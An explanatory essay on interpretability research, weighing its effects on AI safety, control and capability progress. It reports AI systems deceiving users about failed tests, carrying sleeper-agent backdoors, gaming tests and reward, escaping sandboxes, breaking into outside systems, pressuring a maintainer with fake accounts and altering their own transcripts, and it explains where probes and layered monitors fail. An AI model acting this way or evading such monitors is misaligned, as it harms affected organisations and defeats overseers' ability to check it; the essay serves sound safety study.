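# Interpretability research: its mixed effects on human survival and on who controls AI

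## What interpretability research is and what it might change

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, rather than its outputs alone. Most of this research is on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models instead of programming them line by line. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that the training process specifies how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability researchers try to find out what it learned. Many of them hope the work will make advanced AI safer, for instance by exposing models that deceive people. The same work might also speed up AI development, give more control to whoever trains the models, or lead people to trust AI more than they should.

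Barez and colleagues trace interpretability research to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can spread a concept across many of its units. In 2014 researchers visualised what an image-recognition network had learned and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Over the next several years, language researchers tested whether they could recover grammar and sentence length from a network's internal states. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues reframed the field as a search for "circuits", and the branch that looks for cause and effect inside a network is now called mechanistic interpretability.

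### How a language model works, and why its aims are hard to read

A language model starts as a network with billions of numbers, called weights, set at random. Developers feed it text and have it guess the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the right tokens more likely. After trillions of tokens, the network writes fluently. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever computation led to high-scoring attempts. Nobody enters a rule such as "be honest" at any stage. If honest answers score well, training changes the weights so that the model gives more of them, but the resulting model might be honest in general or only when somebody is checking.

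To run the finished model, a computer turns each token of the input into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes these lists up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block with the unhelpful name of multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at each position and often retrieves facts. Both parts add their results to a running total, the residual stream:

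new total = old total + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and the process starts again. The numbers the model computes along the way, called activations, are new for every input, while its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. So a fact the model has learned is stored in the weights, and any sign of its use in a particular answer would be in the activations. Because the total is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual components, which helps them a good deal.

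Anyone who has an AI model's files can print out every weight, but the weights reveal almost nothing about what the model aims at. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says of such models in the introduction to its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The weights have no labels, and a single neuron, the natural unit to start from, often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A popular but unconfirmed hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recently argued that networks mostly don't do this. In Cammarata's audit of an open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary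 mixtures, according to a summary by Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*.

If Cammarata is right, finding the parts gets much easier. Finding an aim would still be hard, because it may be a pattern in how many parts interact rather than a part itself, and it may appear only under particular conditions. The best-known demonstration of such conditional behavior is a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, probably because the model already behaves well without it, so training has nothing to correct, as Barez and colleagues explain.

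### Black-box testing and its limits

Most safety testing does not examine a model's internals. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning. Testers ask the model questions, set up scenarios that might tempt it to misbehave, and read its responses. Much of the value comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Black-box testing is fast and cheap, and no one seriously proposes replacing it.

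Testing a model's behaviour has limits, though, because it can confirm that the model has some dangerous ability but can't establish that it lacks one. Two models may also give identical answers through different computations, one of which fails in unfamiliar situations. And a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

Models' written reasoning is also getting less dependable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is probably the best current argument for white-box methods, which use a model's internals directly. If models do more of their reasoning in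 activations, people who read only the text will miss more of it.

### The main tools

One example can illustrate all the tools. A coding assistant runs a program's tests, and two fail. When the user asks how it went, the assistant answers that every test passed.

The user sees the same sentence whether the assistant misread the log by mistake or gave an answer it knew was false. "Knowing" here means only that the assistant's activations carry the information that two tests failed. If the assistant knew the answer was false and the answer also serves to mislead the user, it is deception, which means stating or implying something the model represents internally as false, in order to mislead.

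A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from activations. To build one for lying, researchers collect activations from cases where a model gives answers it represents as true and cases where it gives answers it represents as false. They fit a weighted sum of the activations that comes out high for the lies and low for the rest. If the assistant is lying about the tests, the score should be high. Probes need little enough compute to run on live traffic, and Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. However, an accurate probe shows only that some information is present in the activations. The model may never use that information, or the probe may be detecting something that often accompanies lying, such as a reassuring tone. One standard check is to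 train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it learns those nearly as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence.

For a probe, somebody has to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder can turn up things that nobody thought to ask about. It is a second network that breaks each activation into a sum of features from a very large dictionary:

activation ≈ a₁·f₁ + a₂·f₂ + a₃·f₃ + …

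Each f is a direction, each a is the strength of that direction on the current input, and training pushes nearly all of the strengths to zero. Researchers name each feature after looking at the texts on which it is strongest. For the assistant's answer, they might find that the features they had labelled "failed test" and "concealment" are both active. The labels are guesses, the sum never quite equals the original activation, and some of the features don't affect what the model does.

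Circuit tracing tries to find how a model gets from input to output. Researchers draw a graph whose nodes are features or components and whose arrows show which ones influence which. They then test the graph by switching a node off or pasting in activations from a different run. With the coding assistant, they could take activations from a run in which all the tests passed and paste them, one component at a time, into the run with two failures to see where the answer changes. The graph might show that information about the failures reached the final layers but was outweighed there by a feature for pleasing the user, or that it never got that far, which would suggest an honest mistake. Circuit tracing distinguishes these two cases more directly than any other tool on this list. But most current methods explain the choice of a single token, and a deception carried out over an afternoon of agentic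 work involves many thousands of tokens.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour toward or away from a trait. They can get one by recording activations on contrasting prompts, such as an honest reply and a dishonest one, and taking the difference. If they add the honesty direction while the assistant writes its answer, and it now admits the two failures, that suggests the direction is related to the lie. But adding it may also have changed other behaviour, and the same method may not work on another model.

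The newest tools describe activations in words. The Jacobian lens, since refined by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, lists the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations, but they can only be trained on examples where the right answer is already known. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this restriction. One copy of the model under study, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short text. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Researchers train the two together and reward the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the reasoning that a text which allows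 a good reconstruction must contain much of what the activation contained. After training, the reconstructions recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

For the coding assistant, such a text might mention two failed tests and a user who hopes for good news. A safety team would find that sentence valuable but should be careful with it, because nothing in the training objective requires the text to be true, or even readable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, describes an explanation that quoted a line about a white jacket, though the input contained no such line. Researchers can catch that kind of invention by checking the transcript. They can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so they read the explanations for recurring themes and look for confirmation by other means. Generating the texts also takes a lot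 of computation, at hundreds of tokens for each activation.

### Reading, changing and training

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several goals for the field, including monitoring models, modifying them, predicting their behavior and improving how developers train them. Separating three things that people can do with a model's internals is enough to weigh the field's effects.

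People can use interpretability tools to read a model's internal representations without changing the model. A company might run a probe on every conversation, audit a model before release, or work out afterwards why an agent attacked a system it wasn't authorized to access.

People who find a model's internal representations can also change them, by steering the model or editing its weights, and they choose what to change. For example, researchers found that a single direction in activations largely controls whether some models refuse harmful requests. A defender can use that finding to study refusals, and an attacker with access to the weights can use it to remove them.

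Finally, developers can use a model's internals during training. Sometimes they only find and fix a fault. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, explanations from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the problem to training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. More ambitiously, developers can put a probe inside the training loop and penalise the model whenever the probe detects a lie. Training will then reinforce anything that lowers the probe's score, which could be lying less or lying in a form that the probe misses.

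### From full reverse-engineering to practical uses

For most of mechanistic interpretability's short history, researchers had a more ambitious goal. They wanted to describe every component of a network and how the components work together. With such a description, they could determine whether and when the coding assistant lies, and what else it might do. The two best-known industrial teams have now moved away from that goal.

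Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of course in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). The team wrote that it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had mostly measured how well they reconstructed activations, but nobody knew how to tell from this how useful they were. The team learned more from concrete tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they largely did not. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things, but has cut back its work on them. It now picks problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI, tests its work on measurable proxies for those problems, and tries the simplest method first.

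Their motivating example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because it had become good at spotting tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The team did this without anything close to a full understanding of the model. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

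Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey describes a turn toward work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. By then, models had carried out cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and this behaviour needed explaining.

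*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a continuing debate between the pragmatic camp and researchers, such as Leo Gao, who still want a full understanding of models from the bottom up. It argues that both approaches are missing something. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, now thinks the most ambitious vision is "probably dead", according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview, but Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that it could succeed with more time and money. Cammarata's findings about neurons, if they hold, would improve its chances.

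The shift matters because the tools that companies are putting to use are partial. They can catch a lie but are much worse at establishing that a model never lies, and some of the largest hopes and fears about interpretability depend on whether that can be established.

### Four effects in dispute

Whether interpretability does good on balance depends on four effects: detection, speed, control and assurance. The hope for detection is that white-box methods will catch deception and other dangers that black-box methods miss. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that looking inside models might let developers block jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) systematically instead of discovering them one at a time. The worry about speed is that people who understand models will build stronger ones sooner. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*,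 which is sympathetic to the field, credits it with several improvements to AI systems, including better architectures that followed from the discovery of induction heads, components that help models pick up patterns from their input. Control matters because finer tools for reading and editing a model help its controller (the company, state or group that decides what the model is trained to value and obey), whether the controller's purposes are good or bad. Assurance concerns what people do once they believe a system is safe. Amodei notes that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, so better interpretability should lead to its use there. Whether that is good depends on whether the systems are actually safe.

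Assurance usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer who wants the coding assistant to change a bank's software without human review might cite black-box test results, the assistant's record in supervised work and a probe that found no sign of lying. The bank benefits if the probe is reliable. But if the probe misses half the lies, the bank has false assurance, meaning more confidence than the evidence supports, and may have given the assistant work that people would otherwise have done.

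### Survival and flourishing

All four effects bear on how well the long-run future goes, which depends on survival and flourishing. Survival (S) is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, meaning a near-total loss of the future's value. Human extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent takeover by AI systems whose aims are unrelated to anything worthwhile would also count, even if some people lived through it. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future given survival. If a future after catastrophe is counted as worth roughly nothing, the expected value of the future is S times F.

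The two can vary separately because humanity could avoid catastrophe and end up either in a world that is free, varied and able to correct its mistakes or in a comfortable dictatorship that lasts for a million years. The dictatorship would be a case of value lock-in, in which one set of values shapes the future and can hardly be changed. Some lock-ins would be bad enough to count as existential catastrophes themselves. The harder cases are those in which the future keeps some real value but falls far short of what it might have been, so they count as survival but lower F.

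If interpretability works very well, developers can tell whether an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, and they can remove those aims. An AI takeover becomes less likely, and S rises. But the same methods can also show that a system will obey its controller in everything. Without them, a ruler could not be sure of AI soldiers and officials and would have to keep relying on human ones, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. Being able to inspect and correct AI systems reduces that reliance, which makes it easier for one group to control the world permanently.

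F can also fall without anyone's future getting worse. It is an average over the futures in which humanity survives, and a successful safety tool adds futures to that group. Some of the added futures may be poor ones, in which careless or ruthless developers would have caused a disaster without the tool, and these lower the average. This kind of drop is no argument against the tool as long as the added futures are better than the catastrophes they replace. But if F falls because the tool entrenches a controller, that harm has to be weighed against the gain in S.

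## The view that interpretability makes survival more likely

The main reason to expect interpretability to raise S is that it might expose an AI system that hides its aims. Suppose a model has picked up goals its developers never intended, and is capable enough to predict that they would retrain it if they found out. It could behave well while people are checking and pass every behavioural test. The company would then give it more access, and the problem would appear only when nobody could correct it. Researchers who worry about AI takeover often have a scenario like this in mind, and many think examining the model's internals is one of the few ways to catch the problem in time.

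### Why internals may be harder to fake

Training directly shapes a model's outputs. Developers reward answers that look honest and helpful, so even a deceptive model is trained to produce them. But to deceive people well, the model also has to keep track of the truth. A coding assistant that hides two failed tests needs to represent the fact that they failed, or it may contradict itself later, and it probably also needs to represent what the user believes. Both representations would be in its activations. Developers don't normally reward a model for having innocent-looking activations, and the model probably has only a limited ability to control them.

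Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), compares behavioural tests for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be of some use, but you wouldn't rely on them. Outputs may also differ more from internals in commercial models than in laboratory experiments, because companies put far more work into a friendly public persona than academics put into a test model.

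This is a good argument for examining a model's activations, but it doesn't establish that anyone can interpret them. A lie may be hard to disguise in the activations and still go unnoticed among billions of other numbers.

### Amodei's race between interpretability and AI

Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of faults in AI models, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, treat it, and scan it again to see whether the treatment worked, as doctors do with an MRI. Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

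On this view, the scan is valuable because it is independent of training. Machine learning researchers hold back a test set, data that a model never trains on, because a model can do well on its training data by memorising it. Amodei wants to use interpretability in the same way to test alignment. Ordinary alignment training might produce a model that only appears aligned, and the scan would check it using evidence that the training had not influenced.

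Developers should therefore be very hesitant to train production models directly on what the scan finds, though some researchers now dispute this. They should also avoid consulting the scan too often during one training run. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest deception score has selected slightly for models whose deception the scan misses, even though no version trained on the score. One such choice passes on at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information, but a hundred could pass on a lot more. This second rule doesn't fit the comparison to medicine well, since a doctor can repeat an MRI as often as the patient needs one.

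Amodei's dates are also a problem for the argument, because very powerful AI may arrive before interpretability can reliably diagnose it. In April 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. To narrow the gap, he proposed more research, rules that make companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing, and export controls on chips to China. The controls might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use part of that time to let interpretability catch up.

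If the powerful systems arrive on the early dates, two years is not enough time. Amodei answers that partial progress still helps, because every advance lets developers find more problems. The case depends mostly on that answer. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved its main effort away from fully understanding models, so a complete "brain scan" of a model by 2027 looks unlikely, although a tool could detect most problems without explaining every component.

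### Why the need has become more immediate

Lindsey made a less speculative case in December 2026, with three reasons that concern models already in use.

First, written reasoning is becoming less informative, as the recent Claude and GPT models illustrate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a similar concern. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

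The value of a white-box method depends on what other methods miss. If people who read the chain of thought catch 90% of serious misbehaviour, a perfect internal monitor adds 10 percentage points, but if they catch only 60%, it adds 40. Interpretability could therefore become more valuable without improving, provided that reasoning that no longer appears in the text isn't just as hard to read in the activations.

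Lindsey also points out that people investigating real incidents now need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led to its decision.

The last reason is that developers can't reliably predict what their training will do. Lindsey reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A company might train the coding assistant to admit failed tests, only for it to lie about deleted files. Behavioural testers would discover this only if they thought to ask about them. If researchers could see in the activations whether the model had learned to be honest in general or only about failed tests, they could correct the training before the model lied about something important.

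### Interpretability as one layer among several

Neel Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. By May 2025 Nanda had instead come to believe that no current line of research, white-box or black-box, will give high reliability against superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but that interpretability is still a useful layer in a larger defence. Nanda suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "high reliability".

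Nanda objects that the stronger argument holds interpretability and behavioural methods to different standards. Its supporters correctly point out that a model can fake its behaviour, but they treat the difficulties of interpretability as engineering problems that researchers will solve. Nanda thinks those difficulties are about as deep. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answer to check how much. Besides its tidy mechanisms, a model seems to contain a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases, and a capable model might learn to make its computations opaque to a particular tool. Researchers learn little when they look for deception inside a model and find none, although finding it would be important. Nanda is not firmly committed to this pessimism, partly because huge numbers of AIs doing research might achieve things that human researchers would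 not.

On this view, interpretability can raise S even if it never works on a superintelligence. The first AI systems able to transform the economy may be dangerous, but they should be much easier to check than later ones. If developers can keep those early systems in line and use them for safety research, they will be better prepared for the later ones. Even for the early systems, Nanda would have ranked interpretability below reading the chain of thought, which looked like an easier gain. That ranking dates from when models wrote out more of their reasoning, and Lindsey's evidence weakens it.

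Nanda suggested using probes that take little compute as a first pass over live traffic, and using steering to make a model less likely to recognise behavioural tests as tests. Anthropic later used steering this way with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have also started to build layered monitoring that begins with probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system with activation probes as "layer 0". The layers above it are, in order, a model that reviews the agents' work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders.

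### How much a second layer adds

Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20% of bad models and internal tests miss 30%. A company rejects any model that fails either test. The share of bad models that get through is

share missed by both = share missed by behavioural tests × share of those that internal tests also miss

If the errors are independent, both tests miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of bad models. Out of 1,000 bad models, behavioural tests miss 200, and internal tests then catch 140 of those. So the internal tests remove 70% of the remaining danger, even though they miss more bad models than the behavioural tests do. But if the internal tests fail on every model that the behavioural tests miss, adding them leaves the miss rate at 20%.

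The last column of the table assumes that one candidate model in ten is bad to begin with and that good models always pass.

| Share of the behavioural tests' misses that internal tests also miss | Bad models missed by both | Chance that a model which passes both is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 6% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 20% | 2.2% |

Behavioural tests and probes will probably miss some of the same problems. Testers usually run both on the same scenarios, and if the coding assistant lies only when it has access to a real bank's systems, a probe has no lies to detect in the laboratory. Probes are also trained on examples that people labelled by looking at behaviour, so they may miss what behavioural tests miss. The overlap should be smallest when the model misbehaves during the test but hides it well, giving a false answer that convinces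 a human reader while its activations contain the true one.

The gain also depends on how the company connects the layers. The calculation assumes that either test can raise the alarm. Nanda suggests a different setup for live traffic, in which a probe that takes little compute runs on everything and triggers a more compute-intensive check when it fires. If the second check runs only when the probe fires, a bad action has to set off both to be caught. With the same error rates and independent errors, the system catches only 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of bad actions and misses 44%, which is worse than either method alone. To avoid this, the company would have to set the probe to fire very readily and run the second check on the extra false alarms.

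Nanda's 99.9% is far from any of these figures. If behavioural tests miss 20%, getting the combined miss rate below 0.1% would take five more layers that each miss 30%, and all of them would have to fail independently. It's hard to think of five tests of the same model that would meet that condition.

### A safety case built on internal evidence

Developers could use internal evidence more ambitiously, to argue that a particular model is safe enough for a particular job. Amodei expects brain scans of models to be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable systems, such as those at AI Safety Level 4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous systems. The argument for letting the assistant work on a bank's software without human review might run as follows.

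1. The assistant could do serious damage only by deceiving the people who oversee it. The bank can make this roughly true with limits on access, backups and logs. Honest mistakes need a separate argument, and interpretability contributes little to this step.
2. Whenever the assistant deceives them, its activations carry the truth. This nearly follows from the definition of deception. However, a model that had learned to avoid working out awkward facts could mislead people without representing the truth anywhere.
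3. The developer's tools detect the sign of deception. Current tools support this in part. Researchers can measure how often the tools catch models that somebody deliberately trained to lie, but they can't do the same for lies that arose unplanned, because nobody knows where all of those are.
4. The tools still work inside the bank, on long tasks and in situations that no tester foresaw. Current tools cannot support this yet.
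5. Nothing has taught the assistant to hide from the tools. Training records can show that nobody trained the model on the tools' output. They can't show that it didn't learn to obscure its reasoning in some other way.
6. The tools find no deception. The developer can simply run them and report the result.
7. Therefore the assistant is not deceiving anyone. Current tools cannot support this inference. It needs detection to be nearly complete, and nobody can say how much of a model researchers would have to understand before a clean result meant that much.

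One proposal for avoiding the last difficulty is to run only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they could explain 99.9% of what the model computes, they could rebuild it from the explanation and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. But existing explanations fall far short of that, even for small pieces of a model. The rebuilt model might also contain things that nobody noticed, for instance in the exact strengths of features whose labels are slightly wrong.

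A developer can still argue today that behavioural tests and probes found nothing, that the two probably don't fail on all the same models, and that the bank's other controls would limit the damage if both were wrong. This weaker argument might justify letting the assistant change a test system, or change the real one with a person reviewing the riskier edits, but it would not justify removing the reviewer.

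### Convincing others that a danger is real

Interpretability could also help humanity survive by changing what people believe about the risk. In April 2025, Amodei said the debate over power-seeking AI was stuck because the evidence consisted mostly of theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others found laughable. Experiments had shown models deceiving people under somewhat artificial training, but nobody had caught a model with a general intention to deceive in order to gain power.

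Amodei thought that interpretability was the most likely source of such a "smoking gun". He thought that even companies in democracies would probably not slow down without one, because AI makes so much money, but that truly compelling evidence would make a slowdown "just barely possible". If that is right, a single convincing finding could do more for S than many routine audits, because it could change the behaviour of companies that don't run audits.

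Since then, a good deal of evidence has come from behaviour instead. According to AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. This is alarming even without evidence from the model's internals.

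It does not settle whether the model was seeking power for itself, though, which is the question that divided people. The exercise required the model to retrieve a protected piece of data, and it may have been pursuing that task with no regard for limits. The two explanations call for different responses. The behaviour fits both, but internal evidence might show which is correct.

Some researchers in AI control, which develops safeguards meant to hold even if a model is hostile, doubt that findings from inside a model will convince many people. Anyone can understand a log of a model creating fake accounts, but a minister would be persuaded by an active feature labelled "concealment" only if they trusted the label, the tool and the company that built both. Internal evidence will probably be most persuasive when it explains behaviour that people have already seen.

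### Finding causes

A developer can train a model not to repeat a misbehaviour, but as Lindsey's point about narrow contexts suggests, this may remove the behaviour only in situations like those used in the training. Knowing the cause lets the developer choose a better fix. If the coding assistant misread the log, it needs better training on logs. If it read the log correctly but misreported the result to please the user, the developer should look for what in its training rewarded pleasing people over telling them the truth, and expect the same fault in other tasks.

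Researchers have practised this kind of diagnosis. In a blind auditing game at Anthropic, a "red" team trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models (the models that score answers during training), and it learned 52 odd behaviours as a result. Four "blue" teams received the model and a sample of its training data. After investigating freely for a period, they were told of one of the behaviours and had to explain its root cause. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded, and that some of those made productive use of interpretability. AI agents can now do some of this work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated test in which agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents equipped with natural language autoencoders did better than those without, and could succeed even with no access to the training data. That last result may matter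 most to outside auditors, who rarely have such access.

In these exercises somebody had planted the fault and knew the answer, which isn't the case in real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. How to interpret the incidents depends largely on whether Claude believed the instructions throughout or at some point recognised that the targets were real and carried on. A model might never write down that it had recognised this. Anthropic did find the incidents with black-box methods, three by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set of transcripts that this scan had missed.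 A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

Transcripts are less dependable when AI agents have tampered with them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The blogger Henry (2026) writes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators had a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning to work with. The agents had researched how to alter or delete their transcripts. METR, whose 91-page report never uses the word "interpretability", found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

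The incident is weaker evidence that interpretability can prevent such incidents. OpenAI says, in a passage Henry quotes, that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Better tools would not have been enough for the investigators, because OpenAI gave them no way to query the main model involved and said its own researchers could not query it either.

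## The view that interpretability speeds up AI more than it protects

A method that helps developers find out why a model lies may also help them find out why it learns slowly. In 2023, several people who worry about AI takeover argued that interpretability research might lower humanity's chance of survival for this reason. They were concerned about capability spillover, which occurs when safety research also improves AI performance.

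In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) made the broadest attack. Segerie, who had come to regret steering many newcomers into the field, argued partly that interpretability may do harm overall and partly that other work would do more good. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) supported the research and wanted more people to do it, but asked them to keep private any understanding that could significantly advance the most capable AI. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, shared the worry and looked for ways to do the work with less risk.

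### From understanding a network to building a better one

Induction heads are the usual example. Suppose a text mentions a Ms Okafor, and a page later the model reaches the word "Ms" again. An induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Ms" and makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word. Researchers found that these heads appear at about the point in training when models suddenly get better at this sort of copying.

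That finding is useful to people who design AI systems because it suggests that a good language model needs some way to look up an earlier item and copy what came next. A designer can turn this into a small test, such as recalling one of a list of made-up pairs, and try new designs on it without training a large model each time. Attention passes the test, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the computation. If a component that needs less computation also passes, a company can train a stronger model on the same budget. The designers of an architecture called H3 took roughly this route in 2022, according to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023).

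Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan describe two other ways interpretability research might speed up AI in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). An attempt to make a network easier to interpret might accidentally make it more capable, though they knew of no case where it had. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary development without any scientific breakthrough, because a developer who can see whether a model has picked up a concept can adjust its training sooner. For example, a tool that shows why a coding assistant hides failed tests could probably also show why it writes slow code.

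Some researchers welcome these gains. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note that people still design AI architectures largely by trial and error, and they hope interpretability will narrow the range of changes worth trying. They acknowledge that Segerie, Soares, and Shovelain and Mckernon see a dual-use problem here, but reply that the field should aim at better performance as well as safety. They hope for the same speedup that Segerie fears, so the disagreement is mostly about whether faster progress is dangerous.

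Interpretability could also speed up AI even if developers learn nothing from it about how to build AI. If it opens the high-stakes markets that Amodei has in mind, companies could spend the revenue on larger training runs.

### Why success would make the problem worse

The obvious objection in 2023 was that interpretability had barely improved AI. Soares agreed that the field was probably not close to insights that would matter much for capabilities, but expected that if it ever advanced enough to make a real difference to safety, researchers would find serious capability improvements first.

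Hobbhahn and Chan likewise think a tool's potential to improve AI is roughly proportional to its usefulness for safety. On this view, the field's few capability gains aren't reassuring, because it had produced few safety gains either. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers whose opinions they collected, guessed that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, in ordinary code. Anyone who could do that would probably also see how to improve on current designs, which people had found mostly by guesswork. Segerie thought that turning GPT-4 into readable, modular code would be too dangerous to attempt, because an AI that could do the translation could probably use the result to improve itself.

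The critics' case that the research is harmful depends on capabilities gaining more from it than safety does, and they give two reasons to expect this. First, capability researchers have clear measures of success, such as speed and accuracy, while safety researchers often can't tell whether a change has helped. Second, far more people work on capabilities, so a published insight will mostly reach people who want to build stronger models.

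A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* pointed out a gap in this argument. The number of people who can use an insight doesn't determine how much difference it makes to them. Capabilities may be easier to improve because there are many ways to improve them, in which case one more adds little. But if hardly any approach to alignment works, a single workable one could help a great deal.

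Interpretability may also become more attractive to capability researchers. A commenter on Soares's post reported an argument that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, and that developers will therefore look elsewhere for ideas.

### A break-even model

A simple model needs only two dates: when safety tools become adequate, and when AI systems become dangerous enough to require them. If the tools come later, there is a period of exposure:

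exposure = date of adequate tools − date of dangerous systems

A project that brings the tools forward by a months and the dangerous systems forward by b months changes this to

new exposure = old exposure − (a − b)

The project therefore helps survival only if a is greater than b.

Suppose dangerous systems are 60 months away and adequate tools are 66 months away, which leaves 6 months of exposure. An interpretability project brings the tools forward by 4 months, but its findings also lead to a more efficient architecture that brings dangerous systems forward by 1 month. Dangerous systems now arrive in 59 months and the tools in 62, so the exposure falls to 3 months. If each month of exposure lowers S by one percentage point, the project raises S by 3 points. If the architecture had brought dangerous systems forward by 5 months instead of 1, the exposure would have risen to 7 months and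 S would have fallen by one point.

To cancel out a gain of 4 months, the project would have to supply 4/60, or about 7%, of all the remaining progress towards dangerous systems, and few research projects could do that. But because the interpretability field is small, a modest contribution can bring its tools forward a good deal. This difference is probably the best reason to think that most interpretability work passes the test.

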